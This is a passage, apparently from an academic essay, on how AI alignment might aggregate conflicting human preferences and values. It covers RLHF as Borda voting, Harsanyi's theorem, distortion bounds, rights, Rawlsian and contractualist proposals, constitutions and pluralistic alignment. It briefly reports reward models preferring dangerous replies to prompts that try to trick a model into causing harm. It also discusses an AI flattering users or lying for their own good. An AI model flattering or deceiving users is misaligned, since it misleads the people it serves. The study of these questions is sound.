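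AI systems might also qualify. By the chair's definition, even a chess program has plenty of preferences. Heathwood's version of desire satisfactionism would exclude the program unless winning attracts it, and hedonism would exclude it unless it feels something. If every system that qualifies counts as much as a person, the owner of one could outvote everybody by copying it. It is not obvious under any of the committee's theories whether a million identical copies have one preference or a million.

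No rule for whose preferences count is neutral between all these views. The choice of rule hardly matters for an assistant that writes cover letters, but it would matter a great deal for one that managed farmland.

### Who supplies the comparisons

In practice, a reward model learns from the people the developer recruited and the replies the developer showed them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of a specific group.

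*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against physical and economic security. People within every country differed widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

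The figure is limited because the researchers picked replies that differed in values, and people probably disagree less about ordinary answers. It also depends on a language model's classification of the models' replies, which was right 80% to 91% of the time on replies whose values the researchers already knew.

A more serious problem for preference learning is that people cannot choose a reply they are not offered, so their choices may not show what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. When models generated four candidate replies in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model for four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

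Differences between demographic groups may be smaller than differences within them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 annotations, mostly from people in the United States and Britain, and reports that raters' inclination to choose actions that show a given trait was consistent across nationality, age and gender. A panel balanced by age and nationality might therefore still have an unrepresentative mix of values.

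How developers process the answers also affects the result. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting among raters can under-represent some social groups. It also cites *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) for the finding that the raters' demographics, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can change how a trained model behaves.

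To save money, some developers have an AI system guess what each person would choose and pay for human labels on only some comparisons. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose setting explicit weights to decide whose preferences get the accurate human labels. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In their experiments with synthetic preferences, using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone.

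Someone still has to choose how much weight different users' preferences receive. Ding and colleagues suggest that an educational assistant might favour users who prefer guiding questions to brief answers. An objective list theorist would probably approve, but a hedonist might ask whether those users enjoy their lessons more.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding preferences together is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to motivate an RLHF method whose reward function represents the sum of users' utilities. The theorem has three main conditions:

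1. Each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, obey the axioms of expected utility. A number U_i can then represent how much person i prefers each option, and a gamble's number is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group. A common stronger version adds that if everyone prefers one option, so does the group.

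Apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking, the group's utility must then be

U = Σ w_i U_i

where w_i is the weight of person i. If the group also treats everyone symmetrically, the weights are equal and U is a plain sum.

Condition 3 requires two options to tie if they give every person the same utility, so the group's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities. Conditions 1 and 2 imply that the utility of a coin toss between two options is halfway between the utilities of those options, both for each person and for the group. The function from individual utilities to group utility therefore maps halfway points to halfway points. Such a function is linear, which here means that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

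The result is impressive because none of the conditions mentions addition. But each has opponents.

| Condition | Who could reject it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals obey expected utility | People who think some values have no common measure | Carol cannot rank the kind reply against the useful one, so she has no single U_i |
| The group obeys expected utility | Egalitarians who value fair chances | A lottery can be fairer than any of its outcomes |
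| Unanimity | The list theorist, the hedonist and the believer | Everyone might prefer what their theory counts as worse |
| Equal weights | People who think we owe more to some than to others | Family or fellow believers may come first |

The economist Peter Diamond raised the objection about fair chances. If Ann and Ben both want the last place on a course and giving it to either would be equally good, expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the place to Ann. Many people think the coin is fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can count having had a fair chance as part of the outcome, but people's preferences might not reflect that chance.

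The unanimity condition matters most for the dispute about value. If all 300 members prefer that the assistant write their novels for them, the stronger version of condition 3 implies that the group prefers this too, but the list theorist thinks that every one of them would be worse off. She therefore has to reject unanimity as a principle about what is better. She might still accept it as a rule about what the assistant may do, since overruling all 300 members would be presumptuous. The hedonist has the same difficulty if everyone prefers something that nobody will enjoy, and so does the believer if everyone would like an invented prize.

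Unanimity can also be accidental. Ann wants to hold the annual party outdoors because she is sure it will be sunny. Ben wants it outdoors because he is sure it will rain, and he wants everyone to go home early. They agree on the plan only because they disagree about the weather, so their agreement seems a poor reason to think the plan is good. Harsanyi's result applies to gambles whose odds everyone accepts, so it does not cover cases like this.

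The list theorist and the hedonist can accept a different version of the theorem, in which U_i measures how well person i's life goes. Condition 3 then means that two options are equally good when they are equally good for each person. Both could accept that condition, and the theorem would then imply that they should add up wellbeing as each of them understands it. The believer would still object, because a duty to God does not depend on anyone's wellbeing. So the theorem supports adding up some quantity, which need not be preference satisfaction.

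### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

Equal weights have no definite meaning until the utilities share a scale. A person's choices determine U_i except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only desk by the window, and each scores getting it as 1 and not getting it as 0. Total utility is then the same whoever gets the desk. Multiplying all of Ben's scores by ten makes the total higher if he gets it, although his choices would be the same.

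Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that some comparisons of well-being between people are plainly true. For example, someone who gives $5 so that a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Hedonists could base such comparisons on similarities between brain states, and objective-list theorists could base them on people's circumstances. Preference theorists have only a separate ranking for each person, with no obvious way to connect these rankings.

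Harsanyi tried to put different people's preferences on a common scale by using extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person or another. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena might also prefer being herself, with her tastes and a plate of meat, to being Laurence, with his tastes and a plate of fish. Extended preferences would provide a common scale if everyone had the same ones, and Harsanyi believed that ultimately everyone does.

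Greaves and Lederman reject this, at least on the usual, fairly undemanding account of what makes a preference fully informed and rational. A list theorist might prefer to be a tormented genius with a genius's tastes than a contented hobbyist with a hobbyist's tastes, while a hedonist might well prefer to be the hobbyist.

They also think that any theory built on extended preferences will have one of three unattractive results. It will rank lives in ways that conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons between people undecided, or rely on a tangled account of how preferences determine what is better, with no independent starting point.

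A developer can always choose a scale for comparing people's preferences. If everyone's best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0, a member who is desperate for the desk counts as having the same amount at stake as one who barely cares. Using money instead assumes that an extra dollar does as much for a rich member as for a poor one, which Greaves and Lederman call highly implausible. Ann and Ben's preferences don't imply either scale, though the choice of scale could decide who gets the desk.

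### What pooled comparisons add up to

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, without choosing a scale or a set of weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise from it, so the match is approximate.

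Suppose the novelist could get one of three replies. A only praises the chapter, B praises it and then mentions the flaw, and C only describes the flaw. Suppose also that 60% of labellers rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. A reply's Borda score is the average number of other replies that labellers rank below it.

| Reply | From the 60% | From the 40% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
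| A: praise only | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| B: praise, then the flaw | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| C: the flaw only | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

A reward model can score reply B above reply A even when most labellers prefer A. In one example, 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward of 0, B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. This error arises because the model must also fit the comparisons with C, and no set of single scores matches all three results. If the replies were equally likely before training and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the trained assistant produces B about 21 times as often as A.

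B is arguably the best reply for the novelist, and the list theorist will welcome its win. But B wins only because C is among the options. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of near-copies among the options can change the learned rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed.

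The result also depends on how the developer cleans the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace disagreement with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. This turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. Labellers never hear about this cleaning step, but it can determine whether the novelist learns about the flaw.

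The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. This protects minorities from the options they most dislike, but critics say it favours bland replies. The religious reply to the grieving user would probably score poorly, even if it meant more to believers than any compromise could.

Voters can also manipulate the Borda count. If the 60% pretend to rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making combined preferences the target partly because of such incentives to lie. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, gives people no reason to lie, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of such a rule. In the novelist's case, it would choose A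 60% of the time and B 40%.

None of these rules measures how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% majority give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, while the minority give them 0, 1 and 0.5. Average utility is then 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. If the majority's utility for B is only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46, below A's, even though everyone ranks the options as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

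The main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students on low incomes. Suppose 80% of users would each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, and the other 20% would each gain 20. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2, but four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to stop mentioning it. A hedonist, a list theorist and a desire satisfactionist could all agree that this is a bad result.

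Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when labellers use different standards, as in Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. On prompts that try to trick a model into causing harm, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the dangerous reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then gave each reply a range of scores and judged it by the lowest. In their best version, this reduced the rate for the combined labels from 25% to 13% and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The method gives people who object to a reply something close to a veto, which seems right for bomb recipes but less so for replies that mention God.

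The effect of who is on a jury can also depend on how votes are combined. Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and had juries of 30 choose among answers to moral questions. On gender equality, the answer that single-century juries chose most often differed from century to century under all four voting rules. Mixed juries most often chose the sixteenth century's favourite under two of the rules and the twentieth century's under the other two, Borda and Copeland. The twenty-first century's favourite was not the most common choice under any rule. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment is evidence of how much the rules can matter, but not of what people in the sixteenth century would have wanted from a chatbot.

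### How far the average can fall short

A utilitarian might not care which voting rule a reward model resembles, as long as average utility is high. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that for some possible population, the method delivers only half the best achievable average.

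They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that users choose between two replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number k. The higher k is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. At k = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

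(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 at k = 5 and about 5 at k = 10.

Suppose, for example, that a fifth of users value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. At k = 5, the minority almost always choose the special reply, and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other replies also split evenly against one another. The comparisons therefore barely distinguish the special reply from the others, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

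Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward scores, achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats more than half the time. Without a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly k when k is large, about twice the minimum. Developers normally impose such a limit, and distortion can then grow exponentially with k. This can happen when most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons and is less accurate on the replies that the trained model has to choose between.

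These are worst cases, not estimates for real users. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the replies people compared and those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens without that mismatch. A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in some cases. Nash learning without a drift limit would choose A for the novelist, because A beats both rivals, even if B's average utility was 0.94 and A's was 0.6.

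Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, but this requirement assumes that utilities are comparable and that the average is what matters. The average can also be high when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once. A developer who wanted such a guarantee would first have to list the groups.

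### Claims that no total outweighs

The novelist has also given the assistant his diary, as notes for a memoir. The other 299 members are curious about it. Each would gain 1 from reading it, and he would lose 200, so publishing it would produce a net gain of 99. A rights theorist thinks this is the wrong way to decide, because his claim to privacy limits what other people's gains can justify, however many people there are.

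A utilitarian would reply that the numbers are unrealistic, because people care strongly about privacy and the members would stop confiding in an assistant that published diaries. In an association of 300, that is probably enough to protect the novelist. But if his loss has any finite value, enough curious readers will outweigh it, and an AI system may have hundreds of millions of users. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences would not help, because the readers are curious rather than malicious.

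Giving his privacy infinite weight would not help either, because even a tiny risk of a leak would then outweigh every benefit. The assistant could never open the diary, and he would get no memoir. Rights theorists usually prefer to forbid certain acts and let preferences decide among the rest. The committee could build a sensible assistant this way, but the list of forbidden acts would not come from adding up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose replacing the sum of preferences with norms that people agree on for each system.

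Russell has answered some of these worries. After Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, argued that people have no single conception of the good life to align AI with, Russell replied that this is "far from impossible to handle". In the exchange as Gardels prints it, Russell claims that summed utilities already reflect plural values. For example, if an AI that maximised the sum took an action that affected only Chinese people, its choice would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and if the action affected only Americans, it would reflect their supposed individualism.

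Summing individual utilities is a fair answer to the fear that a machine would impose one culture's tastes on everybody, and it allows for the wide variation that Zhang and colleagues found within countries. But it counts values only as things people want, so a believer's duty to be truthful would count for less if fewer people cared about it.

Russell adds that when Americans and Chinese people want incompatible things, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether an AI system, the UN, Microsoft or God. He is right, and critics who object to AI systems making trade-offs often forget that someone else would have to make them instead. But this doesn't make every way of making them equally neutral. The 60% and the 40% had to compromise, and the rule used determined whether A or B won.

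In his last reply, Russell considers someone whose deeply held religious belief requires killing you. He says that, by and large, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time", and that this puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. He may mean only that victims want to live far more than believers want to kill them. But if preferences are added up, and a victim loses 1,000 while each believer gains 1, then 1,001 believers outweigh the victim. For the right to life to win every time, the bound must apply to the believers' combined weight, and the result is then no longer a sum of preferences.

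Taken literally, then, Russell's words concede a standard that does not come from adding up preferences. He might answer that nearly everyone prefers to live under a right to life, and that this is what he meant by "we'd say". But that preference would be added to all the others, and enough believers could still outweigh it. It seems more plausible that he expects his readers to accept the right whatever they think of preferences, and most of them probably do. The hedonist, the list theorist and the believer could each accept it for their own reasons, perhaps more readily than they would accept the sum of preferences as the standard.

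## Other targets that claim neutrality

If people can agree on a right to life more easily than on a sum of preferences, a developer might do better to align AI systems with principles of that kind, as several researchers propose. Others want a richer record of what people value, a short list of fixed requirements, or systems that display disagreement instead of settling it. All of these proposals still use preferences in some way, and someone on the committee has a reason to object to each.

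### Principles that people already share

Iason Gabriel thinks that alignment researchers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. Someone who found the true theory could not convince everybody else by argument, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. Fair principles might be ones that people already share, ones they would choose if nobody could favour themselves, or ones they vote for.

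Human rights are his main candidate for principles that people already share. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think rights tend to promote welfare. Rawls calls this kind of agreement, which people reach for different reasons, an overlapping consensus. The hedonist, the list theorist and the believer could each tell an assistant never to help anyone commit torture, and the assistant would then follow preferences on whatever the rights leave open.

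Human rights don't settle most of what an assistant should do. Gabriel points out that negative rights, which forbid harming people, have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. Neither kind determines whether the assistant should begin with the praise or the flaw. Human rights also apply mainly to how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of a machine.

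Codes of ethics written for AI are another possible target. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 of them, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles mean and whom they apply to. For example, fair AI could mean AI that follows unbiased procedures or AI whose profits everyone shares. Companies produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

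### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own social position, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so they can't tailor the principles to benefit themselves. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want humans to keep some control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

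The veil hides people's interests, but their choice also depends on their attitude to risk, which the veil doesn't settle. Harsanyi used a similar device and arrived at utilitarianism, as Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity*. Suppose the committee has two rules for sharing the assistant's time. On some common scale of benefit, the first rule gives nine members in ten a score of 10 and everyone else 1, for an average of 9.1. The second gives everyone 8. Someone who has an equal chance of being any member, and who maximises expected utility, picks the first rule. Someone who wants the worst-off member to do as well as possible picks the second.

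The believer objects instead that he has to set aside his conviction that people owe God the truth, even though he thinks that conviction should decide the matter. Communitarian critics similarly object that Rawls's choosers lack the attachments that make people who they are. The philosopher Iris Marion Young warned that an ideal of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as everyone's.

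Neuman wonders whether a language model could do better, because it is trained on the arguments of many kinds of people without being any of them. But if a model's answers reliably appeal to rights, tolerance and equality, they may just reflect the outlook of certain institutions or of the people who trained it. Neuman notes that calling those answers unbiased would make one morality the standard for judging the rest.

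### Comparing what people have

People behind the veil don't know what they want from life, so they cannot compare principles by how well each would satisfy their wants. Rawls instead has them compare shares of primary goods, which include basic liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. An AI system with this target would try to improve people's shares, especially the smallest ones, and let people use them as they prefer.

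This avoids some of the trouble with comparing satisfaction. A developer can find out who has access to the assistant, and for how many hours, without knowing whether Ann wants the window desk more than Ben does. Learning to be content with little also doesn't weaken a person's claim. The widows near Calcutta who rarely complained about their health would still count as deprived. Since Rawls holds people responsible for their tastes, a member who can write only in Venice would get no more than one who writes at the kitchen table.

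The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods do not serve every conception of the good equally. They are more useful to people with individual plans than to people who think a good life requires a particular kind of society. Suppose an AI system doubled everyone's income and choice of careers. A novelist would have little reason to complain, but a religious community that holds its property in common might find that its young people left, and extra income would not replace them. A liberal can answer, as Patten does about state policy, that unequal effects are not necessarily unfair. That defence is reasonable, but a liberal who uses it gives up the claim to outcome neutrality.

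Capability theorists such as Sen and Nussbaum object that the same resources do not enable everyone to do the same things. An hour with the assistant is much less useful to a blind member if the assistant can only display text. Measuring what each person is able to do would correct this, but it requires something like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which is not neutral either. Hedonists object that a person can have plenty of liberty and money without enjoying life.

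### Votes and fair claims

Gabriel's last source of fair principles is social choice, the study of how to turn individual views into collective decisions. He thinks adding up preferences faces formidable obstacles and sees more promise in letting people discuss principles and vote on them. People would then be bound by rules they had actually endorsed, which seems important for a system that makes decisions for a whole country. But people who were outvoted might have no reason to support the result, and Gabriel adds that the majority could be making a serious moral mistake, as majorities have before.

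A vote of the members would also leave out the literary agents who receive the novelist's letter. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argued that developers have to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects, and that neither aligning it with human intentions nor making it "helpful, honest and harmless" meets this standard. Keeling and Gabriel also think both formulas give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties at once. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes and can differ between contexts.

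All four committee members could accept this in the abstract, but they would need to know what makes a process fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If Ann's claim to the last place on a course is twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery could give her two chances in three.

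The committee has to agree how strong each claim is before it can run the lottery. The hedonist might judge a claim by how much the person would enjoy the course, the list theorist by how much they would learn, and the chair by how much they want it. A process can treat every claim fairly only after somebody has decided what makes a claim strong, and the committee's theories differ on that.

### Norms for each role

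Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose different standards for each kind of AI system. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, while general assistants should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what the user wants, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets the user's values grow without manipulating them, and avoids harming others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information about the person it is helping.

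Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate its standards. They call this contractualist alignment because its authority comes from fair agreement. They think people will agree on norms much more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Norms also allow vetoes. If most users would enjoy having copies of copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences favours copying, but a norm could let the copyright holders refuse.

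This approach works best when a role has a clear purpose. If the association had bought an editing assistant, all four committee members, including the hedonist, would expect it to mention the flaw, because pointing out flaws is part of an editor's job. A general assistant has no such clear purpose, so the members can disagree about what it should do. The chair's ideal assistant does what the novelist asks, while the list theorist's acts more like a good teacher.

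Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) defend a related view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies function despite disagreements that argument can't settle, because people have ways of resolving conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. People don't need a theory of value to know that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should talk differently. But Leibo and colleagues also say that norms are often arbitrary and can stabilise bad behaviour. For example, people in the community of the member whose family never let her study might think it inappropriate for an assistant even to mention evening courses.

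If people cannot agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the ones those people would hypothetically agree on. Each group could run its own version of a system that hardly affects anyone else. For systems that do affect others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

Hypothetical agreements depend heavily on the imagined starting point. If it reflected the bargaining power of the ten wealthy members who pay for the assistant, they could refuse to agree unless they got first use of it every morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a standard on which each person must receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, but they leave the conditions of fair agreement open. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation, which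 would presumably remove the ten members' advantage. Those members might object that they were not asked to be impartial when they paid for the assistant.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI now write down some of their standards for their models, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the basic constitutional method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* The developer gives a language model a list of principles, has it generate comparisons between replies based on them, and trains the final model on those comparisons. This is still preference learning, but a model does part of the labeller's work.

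In one experiment, members of the public proposed principles and voted on each other's. The developer looked for principles with support across groups that tended to disagree, which helps prevent a large faction from outvoting the others. The results included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." All four members of the committee could vote for the first, because each already has their own view of what the right thing is.

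Klingefjord and colleagues object that lists like this do not specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. For example, a principle about stating only proven facts supports telling the novelist about the flaw, while one about positive reinforcement supports the praise. A longer document can rank its principles and discuss difficult cases, but it cannot cover every case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the approach more broadly, including the Model Spec, for relying on the model to interpret the text without any account of what a value is.

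Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail where people reasonably disagree about morality, because none of them gives enough reason to believe that a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it on people who think it is wrong. A constitution does have one practical advantage over preference ratings, because people who disagree with it can read it and say which line they object to.

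### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues want to collect values instead of slogans. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second reflects something she cares about for its own sake.

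Their method, moral graph elicitation, begins with a specific request to an AI system. A chatbot interviews people about what they think matters in responding to the request, and writes up each answer as a "values card". Other participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. The moral graph records these judgements, so a model can look up the values people thought wisest for the situation it faces.

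For the novelist's request, the value on one card might be to notice what he is proud of and help him keep his nerve. The value on another might be to help him see the chapter as a stranger would while he can still change it. If enough people judge the second value wiser for someone about to write to forty agents, the assistant will mention the flaw. They might instead judge the first wiser for someone who has just received his fortieth rejection.

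Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three requests chosen to be divisive, including one about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

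These results are encouraging, but participants give up very little by agreeing that a graph is fair. To pass Rawls's test, people would have to keep to the graph even once they could replace it with their own values. The study also sampled only Americans and covered only three requests.

Some people could also object to how the method defines values. The hedonist considers every criterion except pleasure instrumental, so she might find most of the cards irrelevant. The believer might not recognise his view after the interview. The paper contrasts the rule of following a religious leader's word with criteria from real participants, such as helping a person find people with more wisdom and experience. That is good advice, and an atheist could endorse it too. But if the believer listens to his priest because the priest speaks with God's authority, the card leaves out his reason.

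Edelman and colleagues generalise the idea into what they call thick models of value, which represent people's reasons as well as their rankings. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. The model should distinguish values such as love and responsibility from passing tastes, fads and addictions. If someone puts her career before her relationships, for instance, it should show whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure.

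Edelman and colleagues say that their approach imposes no single vision of human flourishing, and it does leave room for many. But separating values from tastes already favours some theories over others. A hedonist, for example, might rate a taste for hot baths above most people's sense of responsibility. They also want a model that can represent the rejection of slavery as progress backed by reasons, not as an arbitrary change in preferences. Nearly everyone would welcome that, but the requirement is hardly neutral. The approach is also still mostly theoretical, as they acknowledge, so there is little evidence yet of how such a model would sort harder cases.

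### A fixed minimum

A developer could fix the most important requirements instead of asking people about them. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose this in their position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They would train AI systems to be competent, subject to three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Systems that meet these constraints could adapt to different languages, customs and legitimate trade-offs between values.

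Each requirement has a test that does not depend on anyone's approval. Forecasting scores can measure accuracy. An auditor can check a model's honesty by comparing its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Competence depends on results, so a business plan has to produce a viable business, even if raters liked the plan. The user's goal determines which results count. If the novelist wants a publisher, competent help probably includes telling him about the flaw, but if he is writing only for his own amusement, it may not. His preferences still determine the goal, but they no longer decide what counts as true or as good work.

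Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because they expect that a system judged only by results would learn to lie for people's own good. For example, a runner who is told she is more talented than she is may train harder for a marathon. Their rule lets the assistant choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor would, but not invent anything. The assistant could still write the novelist a persuasive letter, but without the false prize. The believer and a Kantian would welcome this rule, but the hedonist might ask why it should always forbid a lie that makes everyone happier.

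Lawfulness is harder to defend as common ground, since a writer whose government has banned her book may not want a law-abiding assistant. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that AI should not help people bribe officials, fabricate evidence or otherwise undermine predictable rules that apply to everyone. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem. If a law requires a system to leave something out, they think it should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires the system to say something false, they think it should decline to discuss the subject, and if silence is also illegal, the developer has to obey or leave the country's market.

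Kazeev and Phan reject negotiated norms as a substitute for the floor, because people with corrupt or dishonest values could write those values into the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could fairly ask who has the authority to set the floor. Kazeev and Phan answer that it expresses what people want from AI when they reflect, such as accuracy over flattery. This is plausible and fits the survey in which truthfulness was the most common request. But this answer justifies the floor by appealing to informed preferences, so anyone who still wants to bribe an official after reflecting has a reason to reject the floor.

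### Showing disagreement instead of settling it

Pluralistic alignment aims to have a model represent disagreement instead of averaging it away as noise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three forms of this approach, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. An Overton model presents the views that people hold and can defend, such as expanding the car-free streets, expanding them with exemptions, or leaving them alone. A steerable model answers from whatever perspective somebody specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. A distributional model expresses each view in proportion to how many people hold it, so if half of a city's residents favour expansion, it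 favours expansion in half of its answers.

An Overton assistant might tell the novelist that some readers would encourage him tonight and others would tell him to revise. The committee could accept this more easily than any single verdict, but the novelist, who wanted help with a letter, might find it maddening. A steerable assistant would let the hedonist and the list theorist each have the advice they believe in, but it would also let a member who likes flattery ask for it. A distributional assistant trained to match labellers, 60% of whom prefer praise alone, would give him praise alone 60% of the time, as would random dictatorship. Choosing answers at these odds seems reasonable for simulating a survey, but not for deciding whether he hears about the flaw.

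Each form also needs a reference group, the people whose views the model should represent. Suppose half of the association's members are poets and half are novelists. When they show someone their work, 80% of the novelists want to hear about flaws first, but only 20% of the poets do. An assistant that reversed these rates, mentioning flaws first to 20% of the novelists and 80% of the poets, would still match the overall rate of 50% exactly. Wu and Bodhwani use the same arithmetic to show that a perfect match with a population can hide large errors about the groups within it. They found that none of the works they surveyed met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism within particular countries or subgroups.

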